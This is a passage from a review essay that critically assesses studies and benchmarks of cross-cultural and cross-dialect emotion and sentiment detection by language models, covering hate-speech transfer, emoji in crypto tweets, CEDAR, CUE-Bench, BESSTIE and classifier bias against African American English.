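A larger study from October 2026 suggests a greater role for language. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on hate-speech data in each of 14 languages and tested each version on the other 13, giving 182 pairs. Linguistic similarity had the strongest correlation with transfer (0.46), followed by overlap in the years when the posts were collected (0.35). Differences in the amount of training data correlated only weakly with transfer (−0.19).

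A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about 21% of the variation in how the pairs ranked, so most of the variation may have other causes. A model trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian, a language from another family, which was nearly as high as the 80 scored by a model trained on Persian. Religion and politics might explain this, but so might the amount of training data, since the Persian set had only about 1,000 hateful posts and the Indonesian set had 4,500.

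Bokaei and colleagues offer shared culture as a hypothesis, based on reading examples rather than measuring culture. Models could detect explicit abuse across very different languages but often missed allusions. The model trained on Spanish caught crude insults aimed at Chinese feminists, but missed a remark that belittled women by recalling how the Yang family ruined an emperor's reputation. The model trained on Korean did much better on remarks of this sort, which could reflect a shared cultural background or just similar topics in the two datasets.

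Cultural closeness explains the results for some language pairs poorly. Sun and colleagues attributed Arabic's success as a source for Turkish to cultural ties, yet in the hate-speech study a model trained on Turkish scored only 58 on Arabic. Script and word order may matter more in some tasks. In an experiment on moral reasoning, *MET* (2026) found that training in English, Spanish or Malay helped with the other two. These languages share an alphabet and a basic word order, but Malaysia and Spain are not culturally close.

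The hate-speech results can help in choosing which languages to train on together. When Bokaei and colleagues trained one model on all 14 languages at once, the score fell by 16 points for Persian and Malay and 13 for Bengali, but rose by 2 points for English. Training on a small cluster of languages that had transferred well to one another raised most scores, by up to 6 points, and lowered none.

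Neighbouring languages often share a culture, so some of the 0.46 correlation may be cultural, and it doesn't refute Liu and colleagues. To separate culture from linguistic similarity, Bokaei and colleagues would need to add a measure of cultural distance for each language pair and test how much it improves the prediction.

### Emoji and words in financial posts

If differences in language cause most of the loss in accuracy, signals that don't depend on language should transfer better. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media*, trained models on English tweets about Bitcoin and tested them on Spanish, Japanese and Turkish ones. A tweet counted as positive if its writer seemed to expect the price to rise. The table shows XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy in per cent.

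| Input | English | Spanish | Japanese | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji only | 77 | 71 | 74 | 73 |
| Text only | 87 | 84 | 83 | 77 |
| Text and emoji | 90 | 87 | 86 | 82 |

Across three types of model and three target languages, accuracy fell less with emoji than with text in seven of nine comparisons. The difference was clearest for a simple word-counting model, which lost 19 to 25 points on text but only 6 to 8 on emoji. XLM-RoBERTa lost more on emoji than on text when it was moved to Spanish, and its text version was more accurate than its emoji version in every language. So emoji keep more of their usefulness across languages, but text is still more useful for a multilingual model that covers those languages.

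Cultural distance from English doesn't predict these results very well. Japanese is a standard example of a high-context language, yet XLM-RoBERTa lost only 4 points on Japanese text, compared with 10 on Turkish. Emoji polarity also correlated more strongly with English in Japanese (0.85) than in Spanish (0.73).

We shouldn't generalise too far from traders, who share an international jargon and have little reason to soften their opinions about Bitcoin. English and Chinese participants read a sad face quite differently, but a rocket emoji in a post about prices is less ambiguous. Another limitation is that GPT-5 supplied the labels for all four languages. Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 80% of a 2,700-tweet sample. Using one labeller keeps the standard consistent, but if GPT-5 labels Japanese understatement as an English speaker would, a model making the same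 mistake would be marked correct.

### How much can five languages show?

The 300-plus runs cover only five languages, which make ten pairs, or 20 if the direction of transfer counts. Seven models and 20 directions give 140 combinations, so many of the runs must repeat the same ones. Repeats make each pair's score more reliable but don't add any new cultural distances.

Suppose there are 15 runs for each of the 20 directions, and 80% of the variation in scores is between directions rather than within them. A standard formula then gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative about distance:

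300 / (1 + 14 × 0.8) ≈ 25

Treating all 300 as independent would make the regression's margin of error about 3.5 times too small. Including v(pair) corrects most of this error, but the pairs still overlap. Each language appears in four of the ten pairs, so one odd dataset can distort 40% of the comparisons.

In a shuffling test, researchers can reassign the five cultures to the five languages at random and count how often the shuffled distances predict transfer as well as the real ones. Five cultures have only 120 possible arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 1/120, or about 0.008, even if the real distances predict transfer better than every other arrangement.

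Correlated causes are also hard to separate in the regression. If cultural and linguistic distance correlate at 0.9, the uncertainty about each one's effect is 1/√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. If the measure of linguistic distance is crude, some of the effect of language will show up as an effect of culture, because cultural distance correlates with what the measure misses.

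Finally, differences between the datasets can distort the comparison, as they did in BRIGHTER. If a study's Japanese data were subtle forum posts and its Spanish data were star-rated hotel reviews, transfer to Japanese would look worse, and a regression could attribute the difference to culture. On this evidence, culture seems likely to affect transfer, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### A design that could settle it

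A better study would vary culture and language separately. Canada and Cameroon would be good countries to start with, since English and French are official languages in both. Researchers could collect posts in both languages from each country, on the same topics and platform, and have several local annotators label each post under the same instructions. A model trained on Canadian English could then be tested on Canadian French (a change of language), Cameroonian English (a change of country) and Cameroonian French (both). If it scored 0.80 on Canadian English, 0.74 on Canadian French and 0.72 on Cameroonian English (invented figures), the change of country would have lowered its score by 8 points with the language held nearly constant.

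Some of those 8 points could still come from local words and events missing from the model's training data. To test this, researchers should have both Canadians and Cameroonians label the same Cameroonian posts. If the model agrees with the Canadians much more than with the Cameroonians, it has learned a Canadian way of reading. If it agrees equally badly with both, it probably doesn't understand the posts.

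One pair of countries would give only one comparison, so the experiment would need repeating in other languages that several countries share, such as Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese. MBZUAI's *Teaching language models about Arab culture through cross-cultural transfer* describes a similar test of cultural knowledge across 13 Arabic-speaking countries, in which examples from one country improved a model's answers about others. Nobody seems to have done the same for sentiment.

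Translating one set of posts into many languages would be cheaper and keep the topics identical. But Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* that machine translation can change the correct label, so native speakers would need to relabel the translated posts. This method would also test only how people in each culture read foreign messages, not how they write their own.

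The study should also vary the amount of data directly. Researchers could continue pretraining one model on increasing amounts of Cameroonian text, without adding sentiment labels. If the drop in accuracy from changing country shrank towards zero, the cause would have been a shortage of text. If the drop levelled off at 5 points while the model still agreed better with Canadian annotators, culture would be the more likely cause of the remaining drop.

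## Can large language models tell how a situation feels in different cultures?

Small models can learn a culture's habits only from the text and labels that researchers give them. Large language models were trained on novels, etiquette guides and family arguments from much of the world, so they may already be able to predict that a guest who keeps their shoes on will annoy hosts in some countries but not in others. Researchers test this by describing a situation without any emotion words and asking how a person would feel. They count as correct the answer that most annotators from a given culture chose, so these tests mostly measure how well a model predicts feelings from a situation, rather than how well it detects them in a message.

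### Pride, shame and early GPT models

In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) first studied word vectors. They translated 271 English emotion words into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese and put them into short sentences such as "I feel joy". For each of the four languages, they used a model trained mainly on that language and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa. Vectors from different models can't be compared directly, so the team compared the distances between words within each model. If joy is close to elation and far from anger in both models, the distances correlate and the models represent joy similarly.

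The multilingual model agreed well with the single-language model for English (a correlation of 0.76), but much less for the other three languages (0.32 to 0.38). Spanish emotion words were also arranged more like English ones in the multilingual model (0.63) than when each language had its own model (0.22). The team concluded that multilingual training pulls other languages' emotion words towards English.

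That conclusion may be right, but the 0.22 is a poor baseline. Separate models learn from different texts, so their correlation could be low even if Spanish and English speakers had identical concepts. The baseline also changed from 0.22 to −0.22 when the team measured distance by the angle between vectors instead of the straight line between them. Comparing Spanish with Chinese would also have helped, because the words may be moving towards one another and not towards English in particular.

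Psychologists had documented that Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people, who accept shame more readily. The team then looked for this difference in language models. In XLM-RoBERTa, pride was slightly more pleasant in English than in Japanese and shame slightly less pleasant, as predicted, but English pride was not higher in arousal. GPT-3 didn't consistently assign a higher probability to "I feel proud" in English or to "I feel ashamed" in Japanese after events such as winning an award in front of coworkers. The GPT-3 test was flawed because the team added up log probabilities over tokens. A Japanese sentence that GPT-3 splits into more tokens therefore tends to get a lower probability, whatever feeling it expresses.

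Eight volunteers rated how natural GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to 19 questions were. They rated answers to Chinese and Japanese prompts lower than answers to English prompts that began "You live in China" or "You live in Japan". However, the difference in the paper's main example may come from a translation error. Asked in English, GPT-4 answered that a resident of Japan would feel nervous about confronting a friend in the friend's home. Asked in Japanese, it answered that this would be fun and would deepen the friendship. The Japanese question used the word *taiketsu*, which can also mean a contest, so GPT-4's answer may have been about a game.

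### The same 400 events in six countries

*CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) expanded the idea to 400 events, such as your parents arranging your marriage without your input. The team translated the questions, then had at least five people in each of six countries label them as joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 29% of events (Germany and India) to 55% (the United Arab Emirates with either Germany or Ethiopia). The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the majority label, in per cent.

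| Country | English prompt | English, country named | Local language | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58 | 60 | – | – |
| Mexico | 63 | 64 | 64 | 65 |
| UAE | 55 | 55 | 46 | 48 |
| Germany | 46 | 51 | 45 | 50 |
| Ethiopia | 48 | 54 | 27 | 29 |
| India | 37 | 40 | 41 | 40 |

GPT-4 was far less accurate at judging how Ethiopians would feel when tested in Amharic than in English. Gemini 1.5 scored 51% in both languages when the country was named, so GPT-4 probably struggled with Amharic rather than with how Ethiopians feel. For India, scores were low in both languages tested.

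Naming the country in the prompt made less difference than Belay and colleagues suggest. They report gains of 21 points for GPT-4 in Hindi and 9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Amharic. But in their tables, GPT-4 scores 40% with the country named and 41% without, and Claude scores 49% with it and 53% without. Both reported gains match the *sentiment* score with the country minus the emotion score without it, so the team may have compared the wrong columns. Over ten models, naming the country in a local-language prompt added about 1 point on average. In English prompts, it added about 3 points for the four commercial models and nothing for most of the small open ones, one of which, Llama-3.2-3B, fell by 13 points.

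GPT-4 seems to have rarely changed its answer from one country to another. In six of the paper's seven examples, it predicted the same emotion for all six countries. For not tipping a waiter, it predicted guilt in every country, although the majority label in Germany and the UAE was neutral.

The German labels are suspicious because 87% of them are neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would beat every model in the study, the best of which scored 72%. The majority label for getting into medical school was neutral in Germany but joy in the other five countries. It seems much more likely that the German annotators understood the task differently, or hurried, than that Germans feel neutral about getting into medical school. So many neutral labels also distort the comparison between countries. The German and UAE labels match on 55% of events, but with 87% neutral labels in Germany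 and 58% in the UAE, both would be neutral on about 50% of events by chance (0.87 × 0.58).

When the team merged the unpleasant emotions into one negative class, GPT-4's score rose from 40% to 62% in Hindi and from 65% to 75% in Spanish. The rise makes sense because valence is the part of emotion that varies least between languages, but choosing from three answers instead of six would raise almost any score.

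### Situations chosen to divide cultures

Most everyday events feel much the same everywhere, which makes them a weak test of cultural knowledge. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CEDAR, a benchmark built from situations that seemed likely to feel different across cultures. It has 1,566 situations, each in seven languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili), for a total of 10,962 items. Of the situations, 1,166 are text only and 400 include a picture. The 14 possible emotions include relief, awe and embarrassment.

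The team selected the text items in several steps:

1. GPT-4.5 turned statements about customs and ethics from existing collections into about 42,000 short stories, each with a question about someone's feelings.
2. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the stories to address the reader as "you" and removed emotion words. Filters then removed toxic stories and those with no social content.
3. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5 each gave every story a provisional emotion in each language. The team dropped stories on which the three models all disagreed, and stories whose provisional label was the same in every language. About 7,000 were left.
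4. The team grouped similar stories and kept the one in each group whose provisional labels differed most in valence and arousal.
5. At least five native speakers of each language labelled the remaining stories, and the majority decided.

Greeting relatives with kisses on the cheek was labeled "happiness" in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili but "embarrassment" in Chinese and Japanese. Serving raw liver to the family was labeled "contentment" in Chinese and Japanese, "embarrassment" in English and "disgust" in Spanish.

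Dai and colleagues tested 17 models. The table shows the percentage accuracy of seven of them, including the best and worst on text.

| Model | Text, average | English text | Japanese text | Swahili text | Images, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.3 | 57.5 | 36.3 | 46.5 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.6 | 53.7 | 43.0 | 50.4 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 46.2 | 55.2 | 37.2 | 38.1 | 40.0 |
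| Kimi-K2 | 45.5 | 56.7 | 39.7 | 41.2 | – |
| Gemma3-27B | 44.3 | 53.9 | 36.0 | 43.1 | 39.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 44.1 | 61.8 | 29.6 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 27.8 | 46.5 | 13.3 | 7.6 | 26.5 |

Claude had the best score in English, but its Japanese score was barely higher than the 28% a program would get by always answering "embarrassment". Japanese annotators chose that answer for 326 of the 1,166 text items. A shortage of training text is unlikely to explain the low score, since there is far more Japanese text than Swahili online and six of the seven models in the table did better in Swahili than in Japanese.

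### What CEDAR's scores can't tell us

The team removed the situations on which the models gave the same answer in every language. Those were probably the easy ones, so Gemini's score of 47% doesn't mean that it misjudges half of all everyday situations.

The filter can also keep situations with no cultural difference because the models mislabelled them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in different cultures feel the same about 900 of 1,000 situations and differently about the other 100. The models give labels that differ between languages for 60 of the 100 and, by mistake, for 180 of the 900. The filter keeps these 240 situations, three quarters of which involve no cultural difference. On each of those 180, the models must have been wrong in at least one language. Later human labelling would correct the answers but would not change which situations are in the test, so the 40 real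 differences that the models missed would still be left out. Two of the three models that chose the items, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were among the 17 tested.

At least 242 of CEDAR's 1,166 text situations (21%) must have different majority labels in English and Japanese, based on how many times annotators used each emotion. The true figure could be much higher, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

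The annotators gave a valid minority label, as well as the most common one, to 6,477 of the 8,162 text items (79%). When the team accepted either of the two most common labels, GPT-4o still scored better in English (a macro-F1 of 0.76) than in Japanese (0.59) or Swahili (0.61), so disagreement among annotators doesn't fully explain the gap between languages.

Step 1 removed places and nationalities from the stories, and the prompts didn't name a country either, so only the language indicated whose feelings the model should predict. A model might know how Japanese people would feel but still be marked wrong because it answered a question in Japanese with what people in general would feel.

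### Too much excitement and anger

The models tested in CEDAR tended to choose high-arousal emotions, such as amusement and anger, too often and low-arousal ones too rarely. Dai and colleagues measured this by subtracting the share of human labels in a group of emotions from the share of a model's answers in that group. On text, GPT-4o's share of pleasant, high-arousal emotions was 14.2 percentage points above the human share, and Claude's share of unpleasant, high-arousal emotions was 10.6 points above it.

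A few words account for most of this. GPT-4o answered "happiness" 1.85 times as often as people did and "contentment" only 0.6 times as often. The excess happiness makes up about two thirds of its 14.2 points. Claude answered "anger" 2.8 times as often as people did. Confusing contentment with happiness is a fairly mild error, but it counts as a change in arousal because the team classed contentment as calm and happiness as activated. The Japanese results also depend on the classification. Models chose unpleasant, low-arousal emotions about 20 points less often than people did, and that group contains only sadness and embarrassment. Many people would say that embarrassment makes their heart race, so the models may be failing to recognise embarrassment rather than choosing calm emotions too rarely in general.

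CEDAR doesn't test whether this bias also leads models to mistake calm, contented messages for neutral ones.

### Should the prompt be in the local language?

Gemma3-27B scored 30.5% on the Japanese image items with Japanese prompts, 44.1% with English prompts and 39.3% with Arabic ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that prompts in the same language as the data may bring out stereotypes. But Gemma is unlikely to have learned much about Japanese feelings from Arabic instructions. It seems more likely that something in the Japanese instructions lowered its score, as local-language instructions did for several models in BRIGHTER. The list of answers could be part of the problem, because it uses *tanoshimi* for "amusement", a word that also means enjoyment or something to look forward to.

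English prompts aren't always better. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and Bachmann (2026) asked models to detect stereotypes in American, Dutch and Chinese contexts and found that non-English prompts seemed to help the models take account of culture. The models also flagged stereotypes too often. Anyone building a system for a particular language should probably test prompts in both English and that language.

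### Veiled feelings in Chinese

Models also need to recognize when people hide their feelings about an event. *Surfacing the Unsaid* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUE-Bench, built from 51,823 Chinese messages and the conversation around them. The messages come from sources including chats, social media, customer service and collections of sarcasm. Each message has one label for the attitude in its wording and another for the attitude it implies in context. The table describes the nine combinations of these labels in plain words.

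| | Implies a positive attitude | Implies a neutral attitude | Implies a negative attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive wording** | Sincere praise | Polite formula | Sarcasm |
| **Neutral wording** | Understated warmth | Plain statement | Veiled displeasure |
| **Negative wording** | Friendly teasing | Report of bad news | Open complaint |

Most Britons in the YouGov poll understood "With the greatest respect" in a sense that belongs in the top right corner. An ordinary sentiment label can't distinguish the phrase from an open complaint.

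Veiled displeasure makes up 22.3% of the benchmark and sarcasm 10.9%. The team deliberately chose sources full of sarcasm and conflict and included no other language, so these figures don't show that Chinese speakers hide their feelings more than speakers of other languages.

The team tested six models, first by asking only for a label, and again by telling them to work out the wording, the implied attitude, the speaker's intent and the emotion, in that order. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent on the nine attitudes and on 25 emotions.

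| Model | Attitude, plain | Attitude, in steps | Emotion, plain | Emotion, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 42.4 | 54.9 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33.8 | 51.2 | 23.7 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.2 | 51.0 | 24.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.7 | 45.8 | 11.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 18.0 | 42.4 | 20.9 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 36.2 | 14.2 | 19.0 |

The emotion scores look very low. Contempt accounts for 20% of the labels, so a program that always answered "contempt" would have beaten two of the models' plain scores. The steps helped every model, though not always because of the grid. Qwen-3-8B did just as well on attitude (42.2%) when the team only asked it to reason freely.

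Inferring the implied attitude is a large part of the difficulty. DeepSeek identified the speaker's intent 79% of the time when the researchers gave it the correct attitude, but only 46% of the time when it had to infer the attitude itself. Even when given both the correct attitude and the correct intent, it named the right emotion only 43% of the time.

### Who decides what a veiled message means?

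Three experts relabelled 300 of the CUE-Bench messages. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.52 for attitude but 0.31 for emotion. The most common dispute, accounting for 21% of their disagreements about attitude, was whether neutral wording concealed goodwill or displeasure. If a colleague replies "Fine, we'll do it your way" (an invented example), one reader hears a gracious concession and another hears resentment. Disputes over whether praise was sincere or merely polite, and over whether displeasure was veiled or open, each accounted for 9% of the disagreements.

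About 81% of the final labels came from models without a human check. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen2.5-72B, labelled 60,000 messages, and the team kept the 20,000 on which the models agreed. People checked 10,000 of the rest, and a language model chose between the two candidate labels for the other 30,000. Of those 30,000, the team kept the 21,823 for which the model's choice stayed the same when the order of the two labels was reversed.

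Zheng and colleagues estimate that only about 1,600 of the labels, or 3.1%, are doubtful. The 20,000 agreed labels alone would account for that many, since a human audit rejected 8% of a sample of them. The model that chose between candidates was right on 89% of the checked messages. If it was also wrong on 11% of the 21,823, there would be about 2,400 more bad labels, and the total would be nearer 8%. Errors are probably most common among the veiled messages. In an audit of 1,500 disputed cases, the model's choice was inconsistent or contradicted the human label for 62% of those with veiled displeasure. DeepSeek's high plain score on attitude is also somewhat suspect, because DeepSeek helped write the answers.

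### When a majority becomes a stereotype

Benchmarks with one answer per culture can reward stereotyping. In an invented example, 60% of people in culture A would feel embarrassed by a kiss from a relative and 40% would feel happy, and the figures are reversed in culture B. The majority labels are "embarrassed" for A and "happy" for B, as if the two cultures were opposites. A model that answers by culture scores 100% on the benchmark but is right about only 60% of the people. A model that always answers "happy" scores 50% and is right about roughly 50% of the people. The benchmark therefore shows a 50-point gap between the models, although their accuracy for actual users differs by only about 10 points.

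Real cultures can differ more than this, but the problem remains. In *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of emotional responses to artworks, the winning emotion got 70 to 76% of the votes within each language group, on average, even after the team removed pictures that had no majority. A model with a perfect score would therefore still be wrong about 24 to 30% of the individual answers.

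The harm depends on how people use the prediction. A translator whose software notes that Japanese guests *may* feel embarrassed can check whether they do, but a chatbot that tells a Japanese woman she must feel embarrassed is assuming that she feels what is typical of her country. Dai and colleagues warn against using their labels as rules for profiling individuals, but a developer who trains a model to maximise its CEDAR score would be rewarding it for doing so.

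### Telling the model whose feelings to predict

*Cultural prompting* means naming a culture in the instructions, as in "You live in Japan". *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of social norms, gives good reason to expect it to help. The study compared the internal numbers of three models when the prompt named no country and when it named one of 75. Naming the United States changed these numbers least, which suggests that the models assume an American setting by default. Naming a country tended to improve the models' answers more when the country was further from this default, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65.

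The benefits for emotion look smaller. The commercial models tested in CuLEmo gained about 3 points with English prompts. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) told models which country the person describing an emotional event came from, and accuracy changed little and inconsistently. Asking a model to play a reader from the same country didn't reliably give the best accuracy either. When a Claude model judged events described by Brazilians, it was 69% accurate as a Brazilian reader and 71% accurate as an American one.

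A prompt can also move a model away from one culture without bringing it much closer to the intended one. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared models' answers to survey questions about values with those of several countries. With a Japanese prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1's distance from Japan fell from 252 to 98. The same kind of prompt raised GPT-5's distance from the United States from 87 to 318 but barely changed its distance from Japan (255 to 253), leaving it closer to India (171) than to Japan.

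A person may also belong to several cultures, or behave differently at work and at home. *Don't Box Me In* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that describes each user as a changing mixture of Hofstede's country profiles. Suppose two profiles seem equally likely at first, and a new message fits the first with a score of 0.6 and the second with 0.2. The first profile gets a weight of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the second gets 0.25. If their power distance scores are 60 and 40, the user's estimated score is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. The system then adjusts this estimate for the style of the message and repeats the process at each turn.

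The method raised Gemma3-12B's average on CEDAR's text items from 31.4% to 41.9%. Most of the gain may not come from the cultural mixture, because MetaMind, a method for reasoning about other people's thoughts, reached 38.5%. CulturalDebate, another cultural method, reached 41.4%. CEDAR is also a poor test of the system's main idea, because its items are single stories, not conversations in which a user could change.

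### Newer models and extra training

Chen and colleagues tested more recent models on 6,792 artworks, each labelled with the majority emotion among native speakers of English, of Chinese and of Arabic. They told each model which group's feelings to predict. Only 13.6% of the artworks had the same majority emotion in all three languages. A lone figure looking at the moon, for instance, made Chinese speakers sad but English and Arabic speakers contented. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first without help and then with notes on what people in each culture tend to feel about things in the picture, such as a full moon. The team compiled these notes from its training labels.

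| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Average | Average with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.2 | 50.8 | 39.6 | 49.9 | 56.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 | 51.3 | 33.0 | 47.9 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6 | 41.8 | 32.0 | 44.1 | 53.3 |

All 16 models in the study did best in English. They differed little in that language, where even the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 got 55%, so several generations of progress don't seem to have helped much with this task. The three companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

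Fine-tuning on labelled pictures raised scores more than notes did. Qwen3.6-27B's score rose from 57.6% to 67.2% in English, from 38.7% to 76.9% in Chinese and from 38.0% to 61.6% in Arabic. Chinese viewers' answers were the easiest of the three to predict after fine-tuning, so the model's low score beforehand wasn't due to those viewers being especially inconsistent. Some of the gain may come from the model learning these annotators' labelling habits. Fine-tuning also made the models' explanations worse, whereas the notes improved them.

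People from other cultures also get such questions wrong. In *MemeBridge* (2026), Qwen and GLM models identified the emotions in American memes better than Chinese participants did, though a Llama model did worse. A model could therefore help foreigners understand how a situation feels in a culture even if it is much less accurate than people from that culture.

Another approach is to train models on preferences from several cultures. In *preference training*, people judge which of a model's answers are better, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those. *CARE* (2025) did this with questions about particular cultures. The average score of one model, Swallow-7B, rose from 3.41 to 3.81, improving in four of the five categories and declining in the other. The test covered cultural awareness in general, so it is only indirect evidence about emotion. The method also depends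 on who judges the answers. If a country's judges are mostly young people from its cities, the model will learn their preferences as if they were the whole country's.

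## How well do systems read dialects, slang and mixed languages?

Young people in cities often write differently from the rest of their country. In Nairobi, a single WhatsApp message may contain Swahili, English and local slang, and a model that reads standard Swahili and standard English well can still misunderstand it. Mixing languages within a message or conversation is called code-mixing. Models can also have trouble with language varieties, which are national, regional or social forms of a language, such as Indian English. A benchmark with a single score for each language hides these differences.

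### Three kinds of English

In *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models detect sentiment and sarcasm in Australian, British and Indian English. Their roughly 12,600 texts came from Google reviews of places in each country's cities and from Reddit forums about each country or its cities. They left out reviews of tourist attractions so that fewer of the reviewers would be visitors. They also kept only two-star and four-star reviews, because a small model could too easily tell one-star reviews from five-star ones.

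For each variety, one native speaker labelled the texts as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not, and discarded those with no clear sentiment. Two of the three annotators also co-wrote the study. A second person relabelled 50 texts per variety, and the two agreed fairly well on sentiment (kappas of 0.61 to 0.79) but less well on sarcasm (0.47 to 0.63).

The team fine-tuned nine models on each variety and tested them on the same variety. The table shows the average macro-F1.

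| | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, Reddit | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The 30-point gap between Australian and Indian reviews is probably not all due to the dialect. In a preliminary test on the two-star and four-star reviews, with the stars as labels, a small model scored 0.79 for Australian English and 0.76 for Indian English. Some of the nine models also seem to have failed to learn the task. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 0.45 on the reviews, about what a program would get by always answering "positive". A few failed runs on the Indian reviews would lower the average even if Indian English were no harder for the models to read.

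The nine-point gap on Reddit is more believable, though the forums covered different topics. The sarcasm scores are harder to compare because 42% of the Australian comments were sarcastic but only 13% of the Indian ones, and F1 tends to be lower for rare classes.

Srirag and colleagues looked for the causes by examining texts that Mistral, the best model, had misclassified. They counted 97 dialect features, such as a missing article ("Kamal is playing cameo role"), in 90 Indian texts, compared with 9 in 70 Australian texts. But Indian English has more of these features anyway. To show that the features cause the errors, the team would have to find them more often in misclassified texts than in correctly classified ones.

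Mistral's ability to detect sentiment carried over well from one variety to another, but its ability to detect sarcasm did not. This may be because people in different countries signal sarcasm differently. It may also be because each variety had its own annotator, so a model trained on Australian labels may have learned one Australian's idea of sarcasm.

### Asking what the speaker implies

Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025), in *Nek Minit*, tried to improve the results with better prompts. They took 150 sarcastic texts each from the Australian and Indian parts of BESSTIE, and 150 American ones from another collection. Their main prompt told the model to work in five steps:

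1. Identify the situation.
2. Separate what the writer believes from what they pretend to believe.
3. Make a first judgement.
4. Check it against the cues in the text.
5. Revise the explanation.

The table shows the percentage of texts that Gemma-3-12B recognised as sarcastic.

| Prompt | American | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97 | 70 | 59 |
| Country named | – | 72 | 61 |
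| Web search allowed | 93 | 74 | 85 |
| Five steps | 100 | 94 | 91 |

Every text in this test was sarcastic, so a program that always answered "sarcastic" would score 100%. The five steps may have made Gemma better at recognising sarcasm, or just more likely to label any text sarcastic. The difference matters in practice because most comments are sincere. If the prompt also made Gemma label 30% of sincere comments sarcastic (an invented figure), then among 100 Indian Reddit comments it would find 12 of the 13 sarcastic ones but also mislabel 26 sincere ones.

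GPT-4o rated Gemma's explanations of the Indian texts from 0 to 5, and the five steps raised the average from 2.6 to 3.8. The average may have risen because Gemma recognised more texts as sarcastic, rather than because its explanations improved. If the texts it didn't recognise scored zero, the explanations it did give averaged about 4.4 with the plain question and 4.1 with the five steps, although the additional texts it explained with the five steps were presumably harder.

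Gemma's mistakes also differed between the two varieties. With the plain question, it took 36 of the Australian texts as sincere and asked for more context on only 9. For the Indian texts, it took 18 as sincere and asked for context on 43. Web search reduced those 43 requests to 4 but left the 18 mistakes unchanged. Search can supply context that a model has flagged as missing, but nothing prompts a search when the model mistakes sarcasm for sincerity.

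### False anger in African American English

African American English has its own regular grammar. In "I be out every Friday", for example, "be" marks a habit. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied how emotion classifiers read the dialect. They started with 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. A program scored each tweet for features of the dialect, and the team selected 875, about half of them with high scores.

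Three African American speakers of the variety and nine other people labelled the emotions in these tweets. For the tweets with high scores, only the three speakers' labels counted. About a quarter of these tweets had a label from just one speaker, and the rest had labels from two. Dorn and colleagues call the results "silver" labels rather than gold, because such a small group can't represent a whole community. The three speakers agreed well about anger, however, with a kappa of 0.71.

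SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of non-angry tweets in General American English and 60% of those in African American English. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake far less often, about 12% of the time overall, but was still 2.8 times as likely to make it with African American English. It also missed joy four times as often in African American English tweets.

The African American annotators marked more anger than the other annotators did in both kinds of tweet, so these errors don't come from those annotators overlooking anger. The exact rates for SpanEmo are less reliable, because the team counted an emotion as present if the model gave it a score as low as 0.05 out of 1. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms in both varieties and might have changed the ratio between them.

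On joy, anger and disgust, the models generally agreed more with the outsiders' labels than with the African American speakers', so they would probably have looked more accurate if the outsiders' labels had been the standard.

Across the full set of tweets, the models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a median correlation of 0.27). The labelled sample suggests that misread dialect explains at least part of this correlation, though people in some neighbourhoods might really have been angrier.

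Extra training on more diverse text has helped only slightly. Latimer, a version of GPT fine-tuned on oral histories, folk tales and similar material, was still 2.6 times as likely to wrongly detect anger in African American English. Language models are also more likely to call a text hateful if it is in African American English, according to a BESSTIE researcher writing for Australia's ADM+S Centre.

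### WhatsApp messages from Nairobi

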